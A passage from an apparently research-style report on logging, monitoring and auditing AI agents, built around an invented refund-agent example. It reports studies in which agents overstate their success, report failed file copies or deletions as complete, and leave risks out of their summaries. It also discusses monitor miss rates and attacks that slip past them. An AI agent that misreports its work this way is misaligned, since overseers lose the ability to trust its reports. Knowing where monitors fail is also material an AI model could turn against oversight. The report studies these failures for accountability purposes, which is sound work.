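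Logs also need to identify the model version precisely. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that ran. In their example, the software requests "claude-opus-4-8" and a version dated 1 July 2026 runs. If the supplier redirects the same request to a newer version in August, a log with only the requested name would not show the change.

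### How much storage the logs need

Each refund task takes 30 steps, and each step produces 5 KB of logs, enough for about 800 words of plain text. That makes 150 KB per task, or 150 GB a month for a million tasks. If the 2,000 shops whose contracts forbid logging handle an average number of tasks, the company stores 120 GB of that. EU law will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Six months of logs from all the shops would come to 900 GB, which would cost 18 dollars a month to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month.

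The total can be much larger if the log saves each input in full, because a model usually receives the whole history of the task again at every step. The first step then takes 5 KB, the second 10 KB and the thirtieth 150 KB, so a task takes 2.3 MB and a month of tasks 2.3 TB. The company can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once, with a list of the pieces that the model received at each step. An investigator could still rebuild the complete input.

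Images are harder to shrink. If the agent worked through a browser and the log kept a 500 KB image of every step, a month of images would take up 15 TB. Six months of images would take up 90 TB and cost about 1,800 dollars a month to store at the same price.

The price of disk space is therefore a weak reason to delete logs early for an agent that works with text. Full logging would be impractically expensive for Srikumar and Nguyen's bank, but the bank presumably has many more agents, and its staff must also protect the records, search them and remove personal data before anyone outside sees them. Ezell and colleagues give both privacy and storage cost as reasons for short retention. They suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an investigation needs more time, and keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious. Their examples of such higher-risk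 cases include agents that help with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account.

The refund company could apply this by keeping full logs only for the 400,000 tasks that end in a payment, which would reduce the logs from 150 GB to 60 GB. But the company would lose records of cases where the agent wrongly refused a refund. The regulator in this example might accept that loss because it asked only about unauthorised payments, but a consumer-protection agency probably would not.

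### What a bare log cannot show

Storing more data does not help if the log lacks the fact that decides the question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) sets out what a record needs to support a legal finding. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether one payment was authorised, but not fairness, robustness or other general properties of behaviour.

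According to Janssen, the record must do two things. It must link the event to the relevant legal category, for example by marking a file as protected personal data. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from or whether a permission was valid at a given time. He then takes a "bare log", which records what action occurred, when, and whether the system permitted it, and shows that it cannot settle four findings:

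- **Whether protected data left a controlled environment.** The log may show that the agent sent a message, but not what kind of data the message contained or whether the recipient was outside the organisation.
- **Whether a person could have intervened.** The log shows that the action took place. It does not show whether anyone had the authority to stop it and enough time to do so.
- **Whether an information barrier held.** The log shows that one agent read a confidential file and another sent a message, but not whether the message drew on the file.
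- **Whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it.** The log shows the use, but not whether someone had already withdrawn or narrowed the permission.

The last finding is the one the refund regulator needs. If a shop lowers its refund limit from 100 dollars to 50 at noon, an 80-dollar refund is proper at 11:59 and excessive at 12:01. A log entry of "permitted" shows only that the software allowed the payment, perhaps because it had an old copy of the limit. The company can solve this by also logging the limit, when it took effect and who set it, which adds perhaps a hundred bytes per payment.

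Janssen claims only that these two features are necessary. A company can label its data falsely or leave entries out, and an unaltered log can still lack the decisive fact. Logs of this kind also miss some flows of information, such as when an employee reads one screen and types into another.

The argument is sound for a log as bare as the one Janssen describes, but it follows almost directly from that description, since a reader cannot extract a fact the log does not contain. Its practical importance depends on how many companies keep such logs and whether an experienced investigator could infer the missing facts from context. Janssen accepts that his criterion would be trivial if deployed systems already record both features. He plans an experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases. The first gets a bare log, the second a log that also traces where information came from,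 and the third a record that adds legal categories. If the first panel does as well as the third on findings that depend on relations, his criterion fails. He has not yet reported results.

The difficulty grows when a violation consists of several actions that are each permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external e-mail. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. In another example, a bank has one agent that advises on deals and another that trades, with a barrier between them. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent. It then holds both restricted information and the trading agent's answer. Neither agent broke a rule of its own, and only someone who can see both logs can see the problem. The paper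 is conceptual and includes no experiments.

For the refund agent, the simplest case is a split payment. A shopper asks for 80 dollars, the limit is 50, and the agent pays 40 twice. A monitor that checks each payment separately finds nothing wrong. To catch this, the company would have to group payments by order, so every payment entry needs an order number.

### Actions spread over sub-agents and companies

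Many agents divide a task among sub-agents. One might read the order, another calculate the refund and a third send the payment. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes why a decision made this way is hard to reconstruct. No single sub-agent makes the whole decision, the evidence is in separate logs, and responsibility becomes unclear as one agent delegates to another. Each log also has its own clock, and the clocks may not agree.

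A difference of a few seconds between clocks can matter. Suppose a shop's manager approves a refund at 14:02:04 by the refund company's clock, but the payment provider's log shows the money leaving at 14:02:03. Either the agent paid before it had approval, or the provider's clock was slow. If nobody recorded how far apart the clocks were, nobody can tell from the logs whether the payment was authorised.

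Solozobov rates four kinds of decision system on six kinds of evidence, including the reasoning behind a decision and any human override. Software that follows fixed rules produces five of the six automatically. Systems in which a leading AI agent delegates to others produce none, although extra logging could partly recover two. These ratings are one independent author's judgements, not measurements. He excludes simple agents with a fixed set of actions, so a refund agent that works alone would probably do better.

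Part of the remedy is to give related records a common reference. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose giving each session a number and recording the number of any parent session that started it. They would also link each session to the outcome it affected, such as a program change or a customer's support ticket. An investigator could then start from a disputed refund and find all the sessions behind it, instead of searching 30 million steps. However, their design makes the parent's number optional, and an investigator would need it whenever sub-agents were involved. The paper describes the components but does not report using them.

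Linking records across companies is harder, because no single company can make the others use its IDs. Anthropic says in its study that it has "no reliable way" to link the separate requests a customer's agent makes through its API into one session, and that it cannot tell whether a financial trade Claude ordered actually took place. In the refund example, the model's supplier would see the reasoning, the refund company would see the whole task, and the bank would see the payment. If the refund company sent the same ID to the supplier and the bank, an authority could ask all three for their records of the same task.

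### Logging standards

If every company names its log fields differently, an authority has to learn a new format for each report. Three standards could reduce this work, but none was both final and in general use by autumn 2026.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software records about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives their status as "Development", which means the names can still change. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version. In August, TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, still described the conventions as in development.

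Companies already depend on OpenTelemetry's AI conventions, although the field names still change. Google Cloud calculates its monitoring figures for agents, such as error rates, from records that follow these conventions. Greptime lists five successive versions with changes to the AI conventions, one of which replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry also tells makers of existing logging software to keep the older version as the default and offer the newer one as an option. Two agents may therefore record the same fact under different names in the same month, and a search for the new name would miss records that use the old one. A report based on these logs should state which version the company used.

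The second standard, ISO/IEC 24970, has a broader scope. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model for logging events in AI systems. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production left, but StandICT.eu's page of the same name still showed it as a final draft in September, so it is unclear whether it has been published.

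The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 is at an earlier stage. The European standards bodies circulated a May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), for comment and warned that nobody may yet refer to it as a European Standard. The draft requires companies to apply ISO/IEC 24970 as well. It is meant to support Article 12 of the AI Act, which doesn't specify what most logs must contain. According to VDE, a German technical association, the aim is to harmonise the standard under the Act. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are generally presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

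The draft's table of contents partly matches the five kinds of content. It has sections on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, events for monitoring after sale, and events that help deployers monitor a system in operation. Another section covers events that indicate a possible "substantial modification" of the system, so companies would have to log at least some changes. There is also a section on continually reassessing which events to log, which would suit agents well because an agent that gains a new tool can fail in new ways.

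Common field names would make reports easier to compare, but they would not supply the facts that Janssen's findings require. The refund company would still have to record each shop's limit and decide what counts as a payment without authority.

### A monthly report for the refund agent

The refund company's report for November 2026 could fit on one page. All the figures in this example are invented. The company defines an excessive refund as one above the shop's limit at the time of payment.

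| Content | Entry | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Tasks | 1,000,000 at 10,000 shops |
| Exposure | Refunds paid | 400,000, worth 12 million dollars |
| Exposure | Tools and permissions | Reads orders, sends e-mail, pays refunds; the highest limit at any shop is 500 dollars |
| Rate | Excessive refunds found | 80 among 320,000 logged refunds, or 1 in 4,000 |
| Near misses | Excessive refunds blocked before payment | 310 in the logged tasks |
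| Events | Event reports sent | One, on 22 excessive refunds after a change of limits |
| Safeguards | Activity logged and monitored | 800,000 tasks and 320,000 refunds (80%); 2,000 shops forbid logging |
| Safeguards | Requests for staff approval | 16,000 in the logged tasks; staff approved 98%, with a median decision time of 4 seconds |
| Safeguards | Tasks that staff interrupted | 7,200 of 800,000 logged tasks (0.9%) |
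| Changes | 16 November | New model version at all shops; 36 excessive refunds in the 15 days before, 44 in the 15 days from that date |
| Changes | 17 November | 300 shops lowered their limits; the agent used the old limits for two days |
| Not counted | Known gaps | Refunds split into parts below the limit; refunds to the wrong person |

Excessive refunds rose from 36 to 44 after the agent switched to the new model, but 22 of the 44 came from the 300 shops that lowered their limits a day later, where the agent was working from old instructions. Without those shops, the number fell from 36 to 22, and that drop could be chance. If the company had listed only the new model, the regulator might have asked it to restore the old one, which would not have solved the problem with the limits.

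The approval figures might worry the regulator more than the overpayments. Careful staff reviewing a good agent could approve 98% of the time, but few people can read a complaint, check an order and decide in four seconds. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer under time pressure may become a "rubber stamp". A report with only the number of approvals would have made the staff's review look like a strong safeguard.

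The regulator could then request the logs behind the 22 refunds and a random sample of the approvals. For each refund, it would need the limit the agent used, the limit in force, the time of the change and the order number. For each approval, it would need a record of what the screen showed the employee, which would exist only if the company was already logging it.

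## Turning logs into counts and rates

In its November report, the refund company counted 80 refunds above the limit but left out refunds to the wrong person. Software can find an excessive refund by comparing two numbers, but finding a misdirected one requires someone to work out who should have received the money. Much of what an authority wants to know about an agent requires that kind of judgement. To count such events, the company has to define them, label the logs, have people check a sample of the labels, correct the count for known errors and state how uncertain the result is.

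### A definition that reviewers apply alike

People who read the same log can disagree about what happened. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models respond to insistent users, three people looked for the same kinds of behaviour in 50 transcripts. For one kind, one person marked two transcripts, another marked six and the third marked none, while a panel of six models marked seven. If these had been an agent's logs, the reported rate could have been 4%, 12% or zero, depending on which person read them.

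Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Correcting for chance matters when events are rare, because two reviewers who mark almost nothing will agree most of the time. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people label 80 test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. One reviewer marked 15 conversations as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common, so they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. Chance would have produced 74% agreement, so kappa was (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

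Experts also disagree. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) asked five professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to test their security, to label 4,897 tool calls by security agents as inside or outside the client's permission. The testers were unanimous on 88.1% of the calls, and their agreement was 0.64 on a version of kappa for several reviewers.

People and models seem to agree more when the criteria are precise. In *iPrefBench* (2026), people and a model checked whether phone-operating agents had met a list of explicit criteria, and they agreed 95.7% of the time (kappa 0.89). In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a model sorted 56 agent steps into broad groups, and kappa was 0.22 for "planning" and 0.14 for "reasoning". The tasks also differed in other ways, so the wording of the criteria may explain only part of the gap.

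For the refund company, "the agent acted outside its authority" is too loose. A better definition of one event would be "the agent refunded an item that the shopper had not asked to return, and no instruction from the shop required it". Two reviewers could test this wording by separately labelling the same 200 tasks, then discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definition. They should choose tasks that look suspicious, since 200 random ones would probably contain no violations.

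### Fixed rules and model judgements

A fixed rule is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same log entry. It is a better choice than a model when the log contains every fact needed to answer a question, such as whether a payment exceeded the limit. A model could misread the amount, would cost more to run and might give a different answer after an update.

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tests fixed rules on agents' tool calls, including rules about customer consent and data deletion. In each of four case studies, the rules raised no alarms in 50 harmless dialogues. They also caught every violation, but the design guarantees this as long as the software reads each relevant field correctly.

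Rules can also cover actions that the agent's log omits. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applied them to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. If an agent runs a script that reads a private key and uploads it, the agent's log may show only the command that started the script, while the system calls show the file and the destination. The rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarm in 50 runs.

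A model's judgement is needed when the customer's words set the limit on what the agent may do. Suppose a shopper returns a blue shirt and keeps a red one, but the agent refunds both, for a total of 45 dollars. The payment is under the shop's 50-dollar limit, so a rule that checks the amount doesn't flag it. A monitor has to read the shopper's message to detect the error.

Caldwell and colleagues gave eight models a general policy and the agent's next action, but not the user's request. The median model caught 0.5% of the violations. When the models could also read the request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

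Even when a monitor judges a conversation correctly, the report may leave that judgement out. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor wrote notes about suspected faults in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes described problems with the basket or with confirming an order. But the monitor's form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The company's pass-or-fail check did not use these categories and reported no failures. Before trusting a low count, an authority could ask what happens to the monitor's labels.

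### How accurate monitors are

Sensitivity is the share of real events that a monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Describing a monitor's accuracy takes both figures, since a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports false-positive and miss rates for a monitor that decides whether the company's programming agent may act without asking the user. Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions such as reading files. A model then checks the rest, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent's own explanations cannot influence the result. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one re-examines whatever the first flagged. Adding the slower check reduced the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but increased the share of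 harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

That 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A refund monitor could make the same mistake if a shopper wrote "please sort this out" and the agent refunded the whole order.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a much harsher test of the same product. The test used deliberately ambiguous instructions, and another Claude model labelled the results, with some human verification. The product missed 81% of the harmful actions. Its fixed rules let some of these through before the product's own model could check them, but that model still missed 70% of the harmful actions it did check.

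| Monitor and test | Real events caught | Harmless cases flagged | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitor, actions from its own staff's work | 83% | 0.4% | 52 harmful actions, 10,000 ordinary tool calls |
| Same product, ambiguous instructions (BestHub) | 19% | 20% | 253 actions |
| GLM-5.2, given the request and earlier tool calls (Caldwell and colleagues) | 87% | About 7% | 4,897 tool calls |
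| Claude Opus 4.8, given the request only (Caldwell and colleagues) | 94% | About 12.5% | 4,897 tool calls |
| Ordering agent's pass-or-fail check (Zhang and colleagues) | 0 of 23 defects | None | 100 conversations |

The false-positive rates for the security agents can be calculated from the other figures Caldwell and colleagues report. Monitors that judge whole runs can have far higher false-positive rates. *AgentForesight* (2026) reports that general-purpose models raised false alarms on between 43% and 98% of safe runs, while a small model trained for the task raised them on 2.4%.

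These results vary too much for the refund company to use any of them for its own monitor. Even for one product, the share of real events caught ranged from 19% to 83%, depending on the test. The company has to measure its monitor on its own agent's tasks and report how it chose those tasks.

### From flags to a rate

Suppose the company can examine all 1,000,000 tasks in a month, and the agent acts out of scope in 0.1% of them, or 1,000. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 800 of the 1,000 real violations and 9,990 of the 999,000 in-scope tasks. Of the 10,790 flagged tasks, 7.4% are real violations, so a company that reported every flag as a violation would overstate the number of violations more than tenfold.

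Most of the flags are wrong because violations are rare. In the tests by Caldwell and colleagues, 7.7% of tool calls were out of scope, and about half of GLM-5.2's flags were right. If only 0.1% of calls were out of scope and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in a hundred would be right.

The company can correct for these errors if it knows how common they are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model-based monitors a method that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It starts from the two sources of flags:

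flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is correct.

The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the company believes that rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, it gets (1.079% − 0.9%) / (80% − 0.9%), or 0.226%, which would mean 2,263 violations instead of 1,000. If it believes the rate is 1.1%, the estimate is negative. An error in sensitivity changes the result much less here. A company that assumed 70% instead of 80% would get 0.114%.

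To measure a 1% false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would need to label about 38,000 harmless tasks. Even then, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from about zero to more than double the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is also unreliable when sensitivity barely exceeds the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction is useless if the monitor flags nothing. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would return zero or less for the batch of conversations in which their reviewer confirmed 23 defects.

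It takes less work to have people read a sample of the flagged tasks, and this method doesn't require the false-positive rate. If they check a random 1,000 of the 10,790, they will find about 74 real violations. This suggests that about 800 of all the flags are real, with a 95% interval of roughly 630 to 970. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 1,000 violations in total, with an interval of about 780 to 1,220.

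Reviewers should not see the monitor's labels, which might influence them, so the company should mix some unflagged tasks into the sample. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested whether coding agents respect written rules, used blind review and found that all 31 of an automatic checker's raw findings were false alarms.

The interval of 780 to 1,220 was calculated as if the sensitivity were known exactly. If the sensitivity could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, that alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 890 to 1,140. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine such uncertainties. In that study, a model decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On pairs that people had labelled, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others. The researchers repeated the correction for these errors 10,000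 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new error rates consistent with the labelled results. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates formed the interval.

The refund company could use the same procedure but draw whole shops at random instead of single tasks, since one mistake can affect many tasks at the same shop, as the outdated limits did in November. It should also not assume that sensitivity is exactly 100% just because a small test contained no misses. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) builds this precaution into its calculation.

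### Finding what the monitor missed

The company still needs to know the sensitivity, which it cannot estimate by checking only flagged tasks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question a chatbot's answers, acknowledges this limit in its own audit. Its reviewers checked only messages that a model had given a certain label, so they could not estimate how many other messages should have received it.

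In the refund example, the monitor leaves 989,210 tasks unflagged, and 200 of them are violations. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged tasks would contain 0.4 violations on average. About two times in three, the reviewers would find none, which would set only a loose upper limit on the number missed. If they found one, they would estimate that the monitor had missed 495, more than twice the real number. To expect even ten, they would have to read almost 50,000 tasks, which would take about 2,500 hours at three minutes each. They would also overlook some violations. When the two reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues disagreed, it was usually because one had missed a defect.

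The company can avoid the search by planting test cases. It could write 500 tasks in which a simulated agent breaks the rules, mix their logs with the real ones and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 400, its sensitivity on these cases is 80%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. But invented violations may be easier to recognise than real ones. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real harmful actions. The two sets involved different kinds of behaviour, which may explain part of the gap, but reporting only the artificial test would make a company's monitor look considerably better.

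Reviewers can also use real tasks and sample the risky ones more heavily. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged tasks involve several refunds on one order or a later complaint, and these contain 150 of the 200 missed violations. If reviewers read 1,500 of these risky tasks and 500 of the rest, they will find about 11 violations instead of 0.4. Each violation found among the risky tasks counts for 13.3, because reviewers read one in 13.3 of those tasks. This gives a fair estimate of the 150, but reviewers will probably find none of the other 50, and if they did find one, it would count for about 1,900. The method therefore depends on how well the company can predict where violations are likely to be.

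A second monitor provides another way to estimate the first one's sensitivity. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share of the second monitor's finds that the first also caught estimates the first's sensitivity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has figures that can test this method, because the number of real events is known. In a coding exercise, each of 1,053 paid testers received one request to approve a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 143, and the monitor blocked 937 of the same commands. The published figures imply that 137 commands were caught by both.

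The monitor thus caught 137 of the 143 commands that people refused, or 96%, although its sensitivity across all the commands was 89%. The usual estimate of the total is 143 × 937 / 137, or 978, which is 75 too low. By that estimate, the people and the monitor both missed 35 commands, but the actual number was 110. Commands that looked innocent to a tester were apparently also harder for the monitor to catch. Two models with similar training could miss even more of the same cases, so the refund company would do better to pair its model with a different kind of source, such as customer complaints.

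None of these methods is good enough to use alone. Weighted sampling seems the best basis for the estimate because it uses the agent's real behaviour. Planted cases are more useful as a regular check that the monitor still works, and a second monitor can help reviewers choose which tasks to read.

### What monitoring costs

The cost of a model-based monitor depends mostly on how much text it processes. Caldwell and colleagues paid $3.22 per 1,000 tool calls for GLM-5.2 when it was given the request and the agent's earlier calls, and $17.64 for Claude Opus 4.8 with the full record. At the lower price, the refund company would pay about $97,000 a month to check all 30 million steps, but only about $1,300 to check the 400,000 refunds. Checking only the refunds would miss a private e-mail sent to the wrong shopper.

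The cost of checking once per task falls in between. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a model that approves or blocks commands from coding agents for 1.9 cents per task, or $19,000 per million tasks. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, which matters if a payment has to wait for it but not if the monitor works from stored logs. Fixed rules cost even less, and Bühler and colleagues found that theirs caused no significant slowdown.

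A company can save more computing by running the heavier check only on cases that a lighter check flags as suspicious. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic did this with another safety filter, and that the extra computing fell from 23% to about 1%. The disadvantage is that anything the lighter check lets through never reaches the heavier one.

Human review may cost more than the software. Reviewing all 10,790 flags at three minutes each would take about 540 hours a month, the work of more than three full-time employees. Reviewing the sample of 1,000 would take 50 hours. A full review could still be worthwhile if the company wants to correct all the violations as well as count them.

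### When the monitor changes

Suppose the company installs a new monitor in December with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and the same sensitivity as before. The agent behaves exactly as it did in November, but the number of flags falls from 10,790 to 5,795. A regulator who saw only the flags would think the agent had improved by almost half, and correcting the new count with the old monitor's error rates would give a violation rate below zero. If the new monitor instead raised sensitivity from 80% to 90%, confirmed violations would rise from 800 to 900 and the agent would seem to have got worse.

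A new version can also catch a different set of events. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the monitor. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

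To keep its reports comparable, the refund company could run both monitors on the same month's tasks and have people check a sample, including cases where the monitors disagree. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system that compares a new policy with the active one in this way and records the policy version with every decision. It warns against treating the rate of disagreement as an error rate, since only independently checked cases can show which policy was right. If the company has kept November's logs, it could also run the new monitor on them and publish a revised figure.

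Changing the agent can cause the same problem even if the monitor stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that error rates measured on one model's output apply to another's only if the monitor makes the same errors on both. The refund agent switched to a new model on 16 November. If the company had measured its monitor's sensitivity in October, that figure might hold for the first half of the November report but not the second.

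## Reports written by the agent itself

A self-report can reach the company while the task is still running. If the refund agent finds two identical requests on one order, it can flag them before paying the refund, weeks before anyone reads the monthly figures.

The agent may also have information that its log lacks. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model describing its work just after finishing it can draw on the internal calculations behind that work, including any it never put into words, while a separate monitor has only the text. They do not yet know how much access to those calculations improves a report.

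A misleading self-report can be an error, an omission or a deception. If the refund agent reports that a shopper has the money when the bank has only accepted the request, that is an error. If it pays the shopper but doesn't mention that it first paid someone else, that is an omission. Calling a report deceptive requires more evidence, because the agent's reasoning or records must show that it had the correct information and gave a misleading account anyway. Four studies from 2026 measure errors and omissions in agents' reports but not deception, so their results do not show how often agents lie.

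### Claims that the records do not support

Coding agents usually end a task with a summary of what they changed and tested, and a busy developer may read little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the session logs. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contradicted it or did not contain enough evidence for it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of them.

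The researchers also sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. It had often done real work and run real tests, but these did not establish what it claimed. One agent sent out a software fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". It had run a real health check, but on the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

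These sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues caution that the 37% figure describes their sample, not coding agents in general. The refund company can infer even less from it about its own agent. The mix of errors may also be skewed, because it includes only claims that a user noticed and the agent then retracted.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model a list of the error types they had found and has it compare each claim in a report with the log. As a baseline, they asked the same model, without the list, whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and the baseline caught 60%. Of the claims FaithDetector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with 79% for the baseline. The macro-F1 score combines these two measures for unfaithful claims, does the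 same for faithful claims, and averages the two results. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%.

About one in five claims in this test was unfaithful. If unfaithful claims were rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector. They recommend the detector as an aid to a human reviewer, who would still need the log to settle a disputed claim.

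A log may not show whether an action succeeded if the result lies in another system. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested agents on a data service with storage at several sites. An agent had to copy a file to a second site and confirm that it had arrived. A separate program, which the agent could not influence, checked the site every three seconds. The file arrived within the 30-second limit in 33 of 56 attempts with seven models. The agents reported completion in 21 of the 23 failed attempts, and did not report it in nine of the 33 successful ones.

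In 19 of the 23 failures, the file never arrived while the researchers were watching, so the lack of a deadline in the agents' instructions explains few of the false reports. In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had checked the state of the system before reporting. Six times it found nothing at the destination and still reported success, and five times it took the successful submission of the transfer as proof that the file had arrived. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it treated an accepted payment request as a completed refund.

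Better instructions helped the agents do the task but did much less to make their reports accurate. When the researchers supplied the exact destination and the deadline, and told the agents to keep checking, failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 attempts. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete. In another test, the agents had to delete a file from every site, and they reported success in 12 of 16 failures. A company that relied on such reports could tell a customer that it had erased their data when a copy remained.

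A second model that read the agent's transcript accepted none of the 23 failed copies, but it also failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful ones. Orzechowski and colleagues got better results by letting the separate program decide when a task was complete. It accepted 109 of 112 copying tasks, some after further attempts, and later checks contradicted none of those acceptances. The researchers assume that agents make mistakes, and they do not claim that their design would stop an agent that deliberately evaded the check. For refunds, the equivalent check is the bank's record of the payment.

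The accuracy of a self-report can also depend on when the agent writes it. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, used a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a telephone company. They told each agent to end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, some changes made but work remaining, or finished. They compared each label with the actual state of the customer's account and equipment.

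OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose an acceptable label in over 90% of cases before acting and in almost 90% after finishing, but in the middle of a task they did so in only 6% to 12%. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels described a stage before the agent had changed anything. In a refund task, for example, the agent might report that it was ready to pay when it had already paid, and an employee who stopped it then would wrongly assume that no money had moved.

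Some newer models have the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the right label in 74% to 100% of cases mid-task, but in only 48% to 64% after finishing. All their errors after finishing described finished work as unfinished. GPT-6 Astra also wrapped its labels in a format that the scoring software rejected, so it scored zero until the researchers removed the wrapper. An authority that accepts reports only in a fixed format could likewise reject correct ones.

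Four of the eleven models tested on the full set of tasks usually gave no label. Wang and colleagues then ran a second test with scripted tasks, where missing reports were a larger problem than wrong ones, often because the agent used its next tool when it should have reported. Agents therefore differ in whether they report as well as how accurately, and the refund company would have to repeat any such test when it changes its model.

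### What reports leave out

A detector like FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so it cannot catch a problem that the agent never mentions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much information reports leave out. They had agents complete 37 programming tasks and stopped each one at four points. They used the full record up to each point to produce factual questions about the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained, which gave 4,799 usable questions in total.

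The agents answered 93.6% of these questions correctly when asked directly. Another model answered 92.7% correctly from the full record, but only 52.0% from the reports the agents wrote for their users. It could answer 73.6% from everything shown on the user's screen, though few users would read all of that. Reports also left out information when the work succeeded. For 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the repair, the reports supported 57% of the answers at the final stage and the full record supported 92%, even though the agents had just been told to assess the remaining risks.

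One agent found that its change could cause a server error. A user who changed their password and then visited the site from another device might see the error instead of a normal logout. These conditions were in the log, but the agent's reports did not mention them, so someone reading the reports would have had no reason to ask about passwords.

The agent more often mentioned an event in too little detail than left it out entirely. Two people examined a sample of the missing information. One attributed 55% of it to too little detail and 42% to no mention at all, and the other attributed 59% and 34%. Adding a brief mention of an event to a report did not help the other model answer questions about it, but adding the evidence improved its score by 19 percentage points. For example, a refund agent that reports "some payments needed correction" has disclosed the problem, but a regulator would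 still need the order numbers, amounts and limits.

Many of the missing facts would not matter to a supervisor, because the questions covered anything the record could support. Two models separately rated a sample of 200 questions for relevance to supervision. On the questions both rated relevant, the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 points. No people rated the questions, so this result depends on how well the models' ratings match what supervisors need.

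An authority could therefore learn more by asking an agent specific questions than by reading its summary. The agents in the study answered from a saved copy of the task, so the company would have to preserve the agent's working context. A model that starts afresh has no memory of last month's refunds unless someone supplies the log. The result comes from factual questions about programming, so an agent might answer less accurately when asked whether it broke a rule.

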